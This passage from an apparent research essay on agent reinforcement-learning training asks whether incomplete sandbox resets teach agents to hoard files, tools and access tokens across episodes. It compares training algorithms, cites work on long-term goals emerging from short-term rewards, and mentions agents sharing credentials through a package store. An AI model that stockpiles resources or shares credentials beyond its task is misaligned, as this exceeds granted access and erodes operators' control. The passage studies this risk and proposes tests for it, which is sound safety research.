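A more worrying possibility is that incomplete resets teach agents to accumulate resources. If files, tools and access tokens survive, an agent could collect them and leave them where later episodes will find them. This would happen only if training rewarded both using what earlier episodes left and leaving something for later ones. Using leftovers can earn a reward immediately, but leaving something behind normally earns nothing because the later reward goes to a different episode.

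GRPO can discourage agents from leaving state behind. Suppose one of eight attempts passes and gets an advantage of +2.65. If its agent leaves the solution in a shared cache and a second attempt in the group passes as a result, both attempts get +1.73, so the first agent has reduced its own advantage by helping the second. If the later episode belongs to another group, the first agent's advantage doesn't change, but leaving the solution may have used up steps the agent needed for its own task.

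Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of episode in the section *Two concepts of an "episode"*. The intuitive episode is the unit that developers call an episode, such as one coding task. The incentivized episode is the period over which training pushes the model to care about consequences. A complete reset helps keep the two the same length, because an action can't affect the next task through the sandbox. With an incomplete reset, whether they still match depends on the learning algorithm.

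Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a very simple agent. In each round, the agent chooses whether to cooperate with its future self or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | ½ |
| Defected | −1 | −½ |

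Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward but takes a full point off the next round's. The researchers set the algorithms to count only the current reward, so an agent that learns as intended should defect. With resets, the equivalent of cooperating is leaving something useful for the next episode.

REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, almost always learned to defect. GRPO belongs to the same family, so this result supports the view that ordinary training gives no credit for leaving things behind. But two other designs often produced cooperation:

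- Population-based training runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. A learner that cooperates benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it can score better and be copied. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.
- Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action. A learner that usually cooperates also usually starts from a good state, so cooperating looks better than it is. In three of five experiments, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

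A similar incentive could arise in agent training if an operator ran several models, gave each its own persistent cache and kept the model with the best results. This selection would favour a model that filled its cache with useful data, even though the model received no reward for doing so in any single episode.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that what one learner leaves behind benefits another. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most settings. It didn't work in a more complex simulation of news recommendations. An operator could do the equivalent by giving each model sandboxes and caches that other models had used. That would weaken the incentive to leave things behind but spread residue more widely.

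The nearest later test uses language models and gives credit across tasks on purpose. In Seq-RL, a method that Froger and colleagues introduce in the same paper, an agent carries out six tasks in one persistent session. The reward for each task combines its own result with the average result of the tasks after it:

*R*ᵢ = 0.85 × *r*ᵢ + 0.15 × (mean of later *r*).

If the agent fails the first task but leaves a script that helps it complete the other five, the first task still earns a reward of 0.15. Credit like this would make it worthwhile to leave resources for later tasks. Adding this credit to the task's own reward improved performance only slightly further. The agents reused scripts from earlier tasks, but the experiment didn't measure whether they collected more than they needed.

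| Training design | Does leaving something for a later episode earn credit? |
|---|---|
| GRPO, later episode in another group | No |
| GRPO, later episode in the same group | No, and it can lower the first agent's advantage |
| Seq-RL | Yes, by design |
| Selection among models with their own persistent stores | Possibly |
| Q-learning across episodes | Possibly |

An agent could also start saving resources across episodes without being directly rewarded for it. Within one long episode, an agent benefits from saving a tool or token early and using it later, so training can teach it to save things generally. Carlsmith points out that a model rewarded only for short-term results may still learn a longer-term goal if that goal earns the same reward during training. The saved resources would then survive an incomplete reset, even though the model learned to save them from rewards within single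 episodes.

No published experiment has shown that incomplete resets make agents gather and keep resources. Agents once shared credentials through OpenAI's package store, which shows that such behaviour is possible, but that incident was not a controlled comparison. A direct test would train copies of one model with and without a directory that survives between episodes, then count how often each saves things useless for the current task. A third copy that gets credit for later episodes would show whether the test can detect the behaviour.

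### The case for leaving some state in place

Persistence may also make agents more robust, as Beechey and colleagues argue for phones. People often use an agent for one task after another in the same environment, and an agent that has trained only on clean starts may not cope well. Froger and colleagues provide evidence for this. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on simulated phone tasks in four ways, then tested these versions and the original model on software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The table leaves out a version trained on sequences without a long history:

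| Further training | Success on separate tasks | Success in one long session | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks, each from a fresh session | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Seq-RL (six tasks after a long history) | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Training with a fresh session for each task did not reduce the loss in long sessions. Training after a long history removed most of that loss, even when the model was rewarded only for the current task. An operator can therefore train for robustness without rewarding agents for what they leave to later tasks. Seq-RL agents also wrote 21–41% less text per task than agents trained on single tasks after a long history.

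The benefit depends on the model. When the team tested larger models without further training, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same in long sessions as on separate tasks, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower on average in long sessions. Leftover files could still mislead any of them. For example, some agents wrote scripts that stopped after a fixed number of contacts, and agents reused these scripts in later tasks. Runs with such scripts succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs with scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. This comparison is observational, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

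These results support keeping state on purpose more than leaving it by accident. The team chose which state to keep, ordered the tasks so that they stayed solvable, and left the grading unchanged. An operator can also plan for leftover state by including used environments in *ρ*, the intended distribution of starting states, and controlling how often they occur. Residue from a faulty reset occurs at an unknown rate and can make a task trivial or impossible.

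The argument for robustness also applies only to the agent's own sandbox. The agent doesn't work in the grading sandbox, so it can't learn to cope with residue there. That residue can only leave the reward unchanged or make it wrong.
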